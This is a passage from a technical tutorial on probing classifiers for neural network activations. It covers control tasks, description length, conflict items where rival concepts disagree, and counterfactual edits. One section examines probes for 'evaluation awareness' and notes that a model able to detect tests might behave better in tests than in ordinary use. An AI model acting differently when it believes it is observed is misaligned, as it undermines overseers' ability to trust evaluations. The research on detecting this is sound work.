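| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, but it can also memorise almost any labels it is trained on, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The linear probe memorises less, but it still gets 71.2% of the random labels right with 45 to choose from.

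Shrinking the probe worked well, as the last two rows show. Training on fewer sentences also worked well for part-of-speech tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list. The right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped too. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time but did little for the non-linear probes. At one common setting, it reduced the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping training early also made little difference for part-of-speech tagging.

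Selectivity can even be negative. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. The random rules were easier because a word's rule never changes, whereas its grammatical role depends on the sentence.

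### When the ranking of layers reverses

Earlier studies had found that probes label parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe showed the same pattern, with 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0).

Most of the reversal comes from the control task. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second, so the probe scores 0.6 points lower on the second layer with real labels and 6 points lower with random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it as a shortcut. The first layer's small lead in accuracy might therefore be misleading, but this doesn't show that the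 second layer represents parts of speech better, because a layer can also gain selectivity by making words harder to recognise.

### Networks with random weights

An older check, the random-weights baseline, keeps the real labels and changes the network. An untrained network scrambles its input consistently, so much of the information survives, as it did in Alain and Bengio's digit network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input, almost as much as on ELMo's second layer. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the untrained network, 97.1% against 97.0%. This probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer, whereas accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

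The two checks can contradict each other, as Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, discovered. They replaced the separate classifier with a prompt. The language model GPT-2 receives a sentence and the word to label, preceded by a prefix of 200 trainable vectors, and its next-token prediction serves as the answer. Only the prefix changes during training. Their results for part-of-speech tagging, in percent, were:

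| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real labels | Trained GPT-2, random labels | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| Non-linear | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

The prompting probe is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best by the random-network check. It extracted almost nothing from a network that had learned nothing, since its score there was close to the 12.58% it would have got by always guessing the most common label.

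To find out why, they ran the control task on the random network too. The prompting probe's control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, and the other two probes also did much worse. If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to learn, changing the network should have made no difference. They concluded that control accuracy depends on the network's representations as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang had relied on this dependence to explain the difference between ELMo's layers, but it means that selectivity does not isolate what a probe adds.

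The random-network result also does not prove that prompting adds little. A prefix works by steering the network's later layers, and an untrained network may have nothing useful to steer. The paper itself suggests a similar explanation.

### Measuring effort in bits

Two probes can reach similar accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the length of a message. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label *y*ᵢ a probability of *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ), the message takes

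*L* = −Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

bits. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits, and one to which it gave 0.5 costs a whole bit. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also cover the cost of the probe itself. Voita and Titov use two methods for this.

In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block contains 0.1% of the data and takes log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob have agreed on a probe design and random seed, so they can train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If a simple pattern relates the activations to the labels, the probe finds it early and the remaining blocks take few bits.

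The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

*L* = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights θ that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the weights from α, and so gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the average number of bits needed to send the labels. Weights that needn't be precise take fewer bits to send.

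Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, it scored 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones. This gap in accuracy is modest, but the online code took 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 55 in the first and 35 in the second for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

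On the word vectors below the first layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). These vectors ignore context, so a probe can't label "love" a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, but the word's random label never changes. Describing the real labels still took only 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these vectors was higher for the random task in eight, but description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

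Description length also separates trained from untrained networks, though less sharply than the accuracy figures might suggest. In a second part-of-speech dataset, the online code took 462 kilobits using the word vectors alone, 294 using an untrained network on top of them, and 192 using ELMo's first layer. More than half of ELMo's saving over the word vectors thus came from mixing in the neighbouring words, which an untrained network also does.

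Description length is still used, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but it doesn't always agree with selectivity. Voita and Titov's codes for the real labels were shorter on ELMo's first layer than on its second (96 against 115 kilobits), so the first layer ranks higher by description length, though it ranks lower by selectivity. Description length measures how easily a probe can learn the real labels. Being able to read word identity from a layer makes this easier, but it lowers the layer's selectivity.

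### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the worry about powerful probes altogether. On their view, probing estimates the mutual information between a label *T* and an activation *R*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average loss in bits per label is never lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), so subtracting that loss from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy.

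Pimentel and colleagues also object to using random labels as a baseline. Real words can be ambiguous, and the control task removes that ambiguity. Choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although remembering words is part of knowing a language. The two teams also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their non-linear probe often mislabelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, apparently because of the final "s". They took this to suggest that powerful probes combine features in ways the network may not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more powerful probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so the weaker one misleads more often.

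But Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their own argument, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. If no two sentences give exactly the same activations, someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence did. A perfect probe would then measure only how well English sentences determine parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, which is much closer to Voita and Titov's question. Their objection is right about the amount of information, but a researcher who wants to know what the network has done with the sentence still has to limit the probe or penalize the effort it needs.

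In place of control tasks they propose control functions, which leave the labels alone and degrade the activation. One such function *c* replaces the activation with a vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the information lost in the exchange:

*G* = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*))

They tried this in eleven languages with a multilingual version of the language model BERT, using fastText word vectors as the replacement. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. The English gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61, and the Turkish gain was −0.13. The true gain can't be negative, because a function of the activation can't contain more information than the activation, so the estimation error is evidently about as large as the effect. For types of grammatical dependency, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by 12% at most.

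The choice between the two controls may matter less than the dispute suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue from theory and experiment that randomly changing the labels is equivalent to randomly changing the representations.

### Controls for other shortcuts

Belinkov notes that random labels for word types suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Researchers can still use a control task for sentences by choosing one that matches the shortcut they are worried about.

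Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied the activation at each token of a language model's step-by-step reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. Some activations led the model to the correct answer, and a linear probe predicted which ones would do so, with an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks on LLaMA 3.1 8B. But activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might only have been detecting each token's position in the reasoning.

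They trained two control probes. The first control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position, and its AUROC was 0.62. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the questions that succeed there are random. Its AUROC was 0.55. The probe on the real labels clearly used more than position. The one exception among the 50 combinations of model and task was the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about causal judgment, which scored 0.52 and did no better than the first control.

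These controls leave other explanations open. For example, if activations from easy questions succeed at most positions, a probe that merely detected easy questions would pass both controls, because each control breaks the link between the labels and the questions.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tests whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training by checking whether a probe can tell them from comparable questions that the model had not seen. The two sets may also differ in topic, style or length, so Braun requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that one can build from the texts alone, using word vectors, character sequences, simple counts and the probabilities that an independent language model assigns to the text. Braun also requires a run with random labels to catch errors in the procedure.

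Further checks include matching the two sets for length and replacing the activations with random projections of them. The researcher also runs the whole procedure on two random halves of the unseen questions, where it should find nothing.

Braun found that subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's could be badly misleading. In simulations without any contamination, a test based on the largest difference raised a false alarm in 3% of runs when the text classifier had 96 features and in 98.8% when it had 1,200. The extra features made the classifier harder to fit and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, so the probe's lead grew although nothing about the simulated network had changed. Selectivity is also a difference between two scores, so it could mislead in the same way when one task is harder to fit for reasons unrelated to the network.

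Braun's final test instead measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. It detected no contamination in real models, even in some that had been deliberately trained on benchmark questions. One result had looked significant at *p* = 0.0075, but the *p*-value rose to 0.0745 when Braun allowed for uncertainty in the baseline.

### A selective probe with two names

The six items from the earlier example show a limit of random labels. Here the items are words, each occurring equally often in the training and test sentences and always with the same activation.

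| Word | Activation | Living? | Small? | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparrow | (2, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beetle | (4, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lorry | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cathedral | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe classifies all six points correctly for "living". The points form a hexagon, and the random labels alternate between 1 and 0 around its corners, so no straight line gets more than four right. Selectivity is therefore at least 100 − 67 = 33 percentage points, more than the 26.0 of the ordinary linear probe on ELMo. The probe passes its control task, but its selectivity would be the same if it were described as a probe for "small".

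The other checks don't distinguish the two concepts either. Alice sends Bob the same ones and zeros whether the column heading is "living" or "small", so the description length is the same. A control function gives the same gain for both concepts, and a random network gives the same baseline. Each check can show that the probe depends on something in the activations that random labels, a random network or a cruder representation doesn't provide, but not whether that something is life or size.

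A control designed for one rival also fails if that rival is co-extensive with the target. Suppose a researcher suspects that the "living" probe tracks size, and shuffles the "living" labels among items of the same size, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with position. All the small items are living and all the large ones are not, so the shuffle changes nothing. The control task is identical to the real one, and selectivity is zero whether the probe relies on life or on size. Labels derived from a rival set of rules, such as a programming language whose commands have swapped meanings, would also have to differ from some of the real labels for the control to work. Mehrafarin and Konstas could rule out position only because activations at the same position sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

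## Testing the probe on held-out items where the concepts disagree

A probe that separates mice from cathedrals could be tracking life or size. Testing it on elephants can show which, whereas random labels can't. Elephants are living and large, so the two concepts give them opposite labels, and the probe's answer can match only one. The same is true of thimbles, which are small and nonliving, so both are conflict items for this pair of concepts. A researcher fits the probe in the ordinary way, then runs it unchanged on conflict items that were not in the training data.

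*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) applied this design to a whole language model, RoBERTa. In the training sentences, two rules gave the same labels, for example "the main verb is in the -ing form" and "the sentence contains the word 'the'". The rules gave different labels in the test sentences, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. For a probe, the discs in Nanda's Othello positions with white to move were test items of this kind, because colour and ownership gave them different labels.

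### Listing the rivals

A conflict item can only test a rival concept that somebody has thought of, so the first step is to list the rivals. Surface features (length, layout, punctuation and wording) belong on every list. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary use and compared them with simple classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

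A probe's direction can depend heavily on how the prompts used to build it are worded. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, giving 36 pairs of wordings. For each pair, Noël wrapped the same tasks in both wordings and used the difference between the average activations as the probe's direction. Directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, but directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. Noël also built a direction that carried no information about testing, and it still reproduced a substantial fraction of the published scores, because surface form alone largely separates the two classes in the usual test set.

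Other common rival concepts are topic and the period a text is about. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) considers probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A benchmark might combine easy questions about the years the model's training data covers with questions about later events. "Correct" and "before the cutoff" are then nearly the same label, and the probe may only detect that a question mentions 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure older questions that the model gets wrong.

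The researcher should also list attributes that correlate with the target in the world, such as gender with profession or snow with wolves, and the labels of the network's own task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, used a network that classifies whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "nobody" and "never" are common in contradictions, so a probe for negation may be detecting the network's prediction instead. A probe for truth may similarly be detecting likelihood or compliance, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests such probes on answers where truth conflicts with both.

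A classifier trained only on the text can suggest further candidates. If year, length and a few keywords predict the labels as well as the probe does, they should be added to the candidate concepts. It is encouraging when the probe beats such a classifier, but the probe still needs to be tested on conflict items. *Structured but Silent* (2026) illustrates why. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a query calls for, with a joint accuracy of 94% across their labels, compared with 83–86% for text classifiers. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60% and the text classifiers to 36–39%. The probes' lead grew, so they were using something besides wording. But they also lost about a third of their accuracy, which suggests that wording had helped them on the ordinary queries, unless the misleading queries were also harder in other ways.

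### Two concepts, four cells

For each rival, the researcher sorts the test items by both concepts:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Living** | mouse, sparrow, beetle | elephant, whale, oak |
| **Non-living** | thimble, key, coin | lorry, bridge, cathedral |

The original six images came from only two of these cells. The conflict items come from the other two, where the labels for "living" and "small" are always opposite. The probe's accuracies on these items against the two labellings therefore add up to 100%. If its predictions match the "living" labels on 90% of the conflict items, they match the "small" labels on the other 10%.

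The average over both conflict cells can hide what happens in each, so it is better to report them separately:

| Elephants | Thimbles | What the probe's answers follow |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | "living" |
| no | yes | "small" |
| no | no | "living and small" |
| yes | yes | "living or small" |

The last two patterns both score 50% against either labelling, which looks like guessing even though the answers are regular. "Small living thing" is also a valid concept, and it fits the original six images as well as the other two do.

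A few conflict items aren't enough to show that a probe's error rate is low. If the probe classifies all *n* items correctly, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 3/*n*. That limit is about 15% with 20 items and 1% with 300.

Unusual items may also be harder for any probe, so a drop in accuracy needs a yardstick. Kumar and colleagues fit a comparison probe for the target on a subset in which the rival never varies, for instance on small things only, where size can't help to predict the label. If *A* is the original probe's accuracy on the conflict items and *A*\* the comparison probe's, their spuriousness score is

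ψ = |1 − *A*/*A*\*|

A probe that gets 60% where the comparison probe gets 80% has a ψ of 0.25. If both get 60%, ψ is zero and the items are simply hard. (The comparison probe may of course rely on some third attribute that nobody held constant.)

### A test or a quiz layout?

Researchers use probes for "evaluation awareness", for example, to study whether a language model can tell when someone is testing it. A model that can tell might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with messages that people sent to a chatbot. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, often multiple choice, so "this is a test" and "this is laid out like a benchmark" give almost the same labels.

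Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, filled all four cells and ran two probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe was trained on the usual contrast, the balanced probe on all four groups. The figures are the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Prompts | Test? | Benchmark layout? | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
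| Benchmark questions | yes | yes | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | yes | no | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Messages to a chatbot | no | no | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Such messages rewritten as benchmark questions | no | yes | 94.5 | 7.2 |

On the conflict items, the standard probe almost always classified items by their layout. Devbunova had already matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the chatbot messages, so length was not the cue. When the messages were rewritten in an academic tone with the same layout, the probe still classified almost none of them as tests, so formality was not the cue either.

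The balanced probe was trained on examples from the same four groups it was tested on, so it could have learned to recognise the groups. This makes its results weaker evidence for Devbunova's conclusion that a probe can learn the real concept once layout no longer predicts the label. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use, although those prompts are tests too, so the balanced probe tracks something narrower than "this is a test".

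The study also shows how easily a flaw in the conflict items can distort the result. A language model rewrote the chatbot messages in the style of a benchmark, and some of the rewrites had an answer already filled in. The standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards.

### Changing one concept in a text

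Elephants differ from thimbles in many ways besides life and size. Researchers can make a closer comparison by editing a text to change the rival concept but not the target, then measuring how far the probe's score moves. *CEBaB* (2022) provides edits of this kind for restaurant reviews. In one review that called the food average and the service terrible, an annotator changed the food to "above average" and left the service alone. A probe for opinion of the service should give both versions the same score. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), annotators expanded 2,299 original reviews into 15,089 texts through such edits.

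Klein used these edits and others to compare four measures of a probe's score *s*, with a target *T* and a rival *N* that are each 0 or 1:

- DEC is the AUROC for *T* on test data in which *N* matches *T* as often as it did in training. This is the usual measure of a probe.
- LEAK measures how well *s* predicts *N* when *T* stays fixed. It is the distance of that AUROC from 0.5, averaged over the two values of *T*.
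- CONFLICT is the AUROC for *T* on the conflict items alone.
- CF_N is the average change in *s* when an edit flips only *N*, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. It is positive when the score moves the way the training correlation would predict. At 1, changing the rival moves the score as much as changing the target would.

The two scores from Klein's proof, *T* and *T* + 0.5*N*, show why one measure isn't enough. Two more scores help to complete the picture. Assume that *T* and *N* match in 90% of the ordinary test data and that each value of *T* is equally common:

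| Score | DEC | LEAK | CONFLICT | CF_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *T* + 0.5*N* | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *T* + 1.5*N* | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| −*N* | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | undefined |

Under *T* + 0.5*N*, a conflict item with the target scores 1 and one without it scores 0.5. The order is still right, so CONFLICT, like DEC, doesn't detect the dependence on *N*. CONFLICT drops sharply only when the rival outweighs the target, as in *T* + 1.5*N*, which puts every conflict item in the wrong order and still has a DEC of 0.99. Real scores vary within each cell, so even a modest dependence on *N* brings the scores in the two conflict cells close enough to overlap, and CONFLICT starts to fall at a smaller weight on *N*.

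As Klein also warns, a score that contains only the absence of *N*, as in the last row, gets a perfect CONFLICT because *T* and *N* are always opposite on those items. CONFLICT is therefore meaningful only alongside DEC. LEAK measures whether the score reveals *N*, but not how much *N* changes the score, so in this noiseless setting it would be 0.5 even for *T* + 0.01*N*.

Psychologists have long checked their tests in the same way. An anxiety questionnaire may correlate with a depression questionnaire, since the two conditions often occur together. But among equally anxious people, the anxiety score shouldn't rise with depression. Psychologists call this kind of evidence discriminant validity, and LEAK and CF_N are ways to look for it in a probe. Convergent evidence, which shows that a score responds to its target, is much easier to get.

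### Seventy probes for each concept

Klein fitted 70 standard probes per setting, using ten variants of three fitting methods at each of seven layers, on the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training data, target and rival matched 90% of the time. The table gives the range of CF_N among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one's:

| Texts | Target | Rival | Edits accepted | CF_N, Qwen | CF_N, Gemma |
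|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | opinion of service | opinion of food | 41% | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | 93% | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | negative opinion | negation words | 58% | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | negative opinion | self-reference | 68% | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

The restaurant probes did badly on conflict items. For Qwen, the best AUROC on ordinary test data was 0.966, but probes within 0.01 of it had CONFLICT values between 0.44 and 0.69, so some ranked the conflict items worse than chance. Neither AUROC nor convergent evidence showed which probes were less sensitive to the rival concept, food. When an edit changed the opinion of the service, every near-best restaurant probe moved by 84–119% of the gap between the classes, as a service probe should, but the same probes' sensitivity to food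 ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

In an additional dataset of online comments, the target was toxicity and the rival was whether a comment mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. After training on data where the two matched 90% of the time, all the near-best probes had a CONFLICT below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

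These results depend on the edits changing the rival and nothing else. Crowd workers wrote the restaurant edits and a language model wrote the others. Two language models then judged each pair of texts without knowing which one was the edit or what it was supposed to change. Klein kept a pair only if both judges agreed that the target was the same, that nothing else of importance had changed and that the text still read fluently. (For the Amazon reviews, a word list checked whether the rival had changed.)

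Klein tested the judges by planting errors in edits they had already accepted. Both judges accepted at most 10% of the edits with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled text. They accepted 52–88% of edits with a minor factual change, which the rules allowed. The restaurant reviews also had human labels, which marked 94% of the accepted pairs as correct, compared with 83% of all the pairs judged. But the judges had rejected half of the correct pairs.

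Any edit might move a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved the scores by 1–6% of the gap between the classes. For the restaurant reviews, the placebo edits are too small to be a fair baseline, because the crowd workers rewrote much more of each text.

### What reduces the dependence

With balanced training data, in which target and rival matched only half the time, editing the rival produced an average shift of at most 8% of the gap in the biographies and both Amazon settings. The restaurant reviews were again the exception, with a CF_N of up to 0.28 for Qwen. Averages there also understate the size of individual shifts, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. In a typical restaurant probe, the net shift was 7% of the gap, but the average size of a shift, ignoring direction, was 25%.

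The network may be part of the reason. In the restaurant reviews, the direction in the activations that separates good from bad service is close to the direction for good and bad food, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. A probe that subtracts one class average from the other will pick up some of the food direction even from perfectly balanced data.

Balanced data aren't always available, so Klein also tried choosing the existing probe with the highest CONFLICT. Researchers normally choose the one with the highest AUROC on a development set. Choosing by CONFLICT requires labels for the rival but no edits. For Qwen, it reduced CF_N from 0.69 to 0.54 on the restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.13 on the biographies. AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. The method changed little in the negation setting, where the probe normally chosen was already insensitive to the rival.

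Klein improved the results more by removing the rival's direction from the activations before fitting some of the probes. (Removing a direction while the network is running is a different experiment, which tests what the network uses.) When these probes were among the candidates, CONFLICT always selected one of them, and CF_N fell to 0.34 for the restaurant reviews and 0.03 for the biographies. Changing the food still moved the restaurant score a third of the way to the other service class.

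Klein lists several limits. Each setting tests one named rival, so a probe that passes may still depend on something else. The experiments covered only linear probes on two medium-sized models, and few restaurant probes met the strict standard for equal accuracy. The edits are also imperfect. Two other language models each labelled between 12% and 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as wrong, for instance because "not ordinary" is weaker praise than "one-of-a-kind".

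Editing doesn't work for some rival concepts. The judges rejected most attempts to swap the group named in an online comment, because the swap usually changed the claim too. "The baker discriminated against the gay couple" makes a different accusation if the couple is straight. In such cases the researcher has to find conflict items in naturally written text.

### Horse probes trained without horses

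Image networks have the same problem with backgrounds. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, set out to build probes that were wrong on purpose. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Fit an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses until it has mistaken 50 of them for horse pictures.
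3. Fit a new probe that treats those 50 mistakes as the positive examples and ordinary horseless pictures as the negative ones.
4. Test both probes on new pictures, half of which contain a horse.

The new probes were trained without any examples of their concept, but they averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for each concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which share a room.

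Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations. Their pictures of what the probes respond to support this, since the "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation. But their comparison of accuracies probably overstates how much accuracy comes from such correlations. They used the ordinary probe to select the new probe's training examples, so the new probe partly reproduces what the ordinary one had learned, including anything about horses. Many of the mistakes may also have been pictures of cows or dogs, which have legs and fur like horses, and those features are not really spurious cues.

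They also made conflict items by cutting out the objects and pasting them onto random backgrounds. Ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. Probes trained on outlines of the objects started at only 63% but fell less, to 59%. Some of the drop may come from the network rather than the probes. An object only had to fill 1% of a picture to qualify, so a new background could replace nearly everything the network saw, and the network itself may struggle to recognise a cut-out horse in a kitchen. Checking whether the network still names the object correctly would help to separate the two explanations.

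More training data helped the ordinary probes but not those that subtract one class average from the other. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one without grass barely changes the class average, but logistic regression can move its boundary to fit that picture. The averaging method is therefore a poor choice for a researcher who adds a few conflict items to the training set.

### How much correlation a probe can tolerate

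In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then varied how strongly the labels correlated, for example positive sentiment with science. They fitted probes on the small language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and measured how strongly each probe's score correlated with its own concept on a separate test set.

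The probes performed about equally well at training correlations up to about 0.5 and worse above that. At a correlation of 1, nothing can separate the concepts without further assumptions, as explained at the start. Mueller and colleagues note that a couple of training items where the concepts disagree are enough in theory, but in practice the probes got worse while many such items remained.

Klein's results only partly fit this threshold. If target and rival match in 70% of balanced data, their correlation is 0.4, which should be safe. At that level, CF_N was below 0.10 in both Amazon settings and at most 0.14 in the biographies, but it ranged from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen in the restaurant reviews. The two studies measure different things, and a score can correlate well with its own concept while also changing with another. Opinions of food and service are also much closer to each other than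 sentiment and subject area are, so a correlation that is safe for one pair of concepts may not be safe for another.

Mueller and colleagues also studied sparse autoencoders, which convert an activation into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Most features predicted only one of the four concepts, but increasing a single feature while the model was running often changed several. A feature that predicts only one concept can therefore still affect others.

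### A mixed score from separate features

If a "living" probe groups elephants with cathedrals on conflict items, its score tracks size. The network may still represent life, because a network can represent both concepts and a different probe might find the other one. Likewise, a probe that passes every test for "living" doesn't show that the network ignores size.

Results in between are even easier to misread. A score that depends partly on the target and partly on the rival may suggest that the network blends the two, but the fitting procedure can do the blending. Kumar and colleagues proved this for max-margin probes, which choose the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. (Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same boundary when it can separate the classes perfectly.)

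A small example shows how it happens. Suppose a network keeps the two concepts completely apart, with one entry of the activation for the target and another for the rival:

| Item | Target entry | Rival entry | Label | Score from target alone | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | positive | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | 3 | −1 | positive | 3 | 1.41 |
| C | −1 | −1 | negative | −1 | −1.41 |
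| D | −3 | 1 | negative | −3 | −1.41 |

The target entry gives the right label for every item. The rival entry has the right sign for only two of the four, no better than guessing. But the boundary of a probe that uses only the target passes within 1 of items A and C. Giving both entries a weight of 0.71 keeps every item 1.41 from the boundary, the largest margin possible for weights of the same overall length. The max-margin probe therefore relies on the rival as much as on the target. Kumar and colleagues show that such a probe relies on the rival whenever the rival's features separate the items closest to the target-only boundary, even if the target's features are enough for perfect accuracy.

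A conflict item with a target entry of 0.5 and a rival entry of −1 scores 0.71 × (0.5 − 1), or about −0.35. The probe therefore classifies it as negative, although the network's entry for the target is positive. The score doesn't measure the target alone because the probe's weights combine the two entries, but nothing in the network corresponds to that combination.

The results on Klein's biographies suggest that real probes blend concepts in this way too. For Qwen, the ordinary logistic probe had a CF_N of 0.22, and the one fitted after removing the gender direction had a CF_N of 0.07, with equivalent AUROC. Both probes were applied to the same network, so its activations alone can't explain the higher figure. The restaurant reviews are harder to interpret because the directions for food and service are close together in the activations, so some of the mixing may come from the network itself.

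## Training a second probe on a rival labelling

Elephants and thimbles can show that a "living" probe really tracks size, but they don't show whether some other probe could read "living" from the same activations. To find out how well the activations support each concept, a researcher can train one probe for each and compare them:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and store the activations.
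2. Label the inputs by the target concept, fit a probe and measure its accuracy on held-out inputs.
3. Relabel the same inputs by the rival concept, or by a rival set of rules, and leave the activations alone.
4. Fit a new probe of the same design, with the same training settings, to the new labels.
5. Compare the two accuracies.

A control task also involves training a second probe, but on random labels, which the probe can only memorise. A rival labelling follows a rule that a probe could learn, so it is harder for the first probe to outperform the second.

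The two labellings must differ on a fair number of inputs. A probe's accuracy on one labelling can differ from its accuracy on the other by at most the share of inputs on which the labels differ. The same limit applies to the difference in accuracy between the best probe for each labelling. On the original six images that share is zero, so the second probe is identical to the first.

### When the comparison is fair

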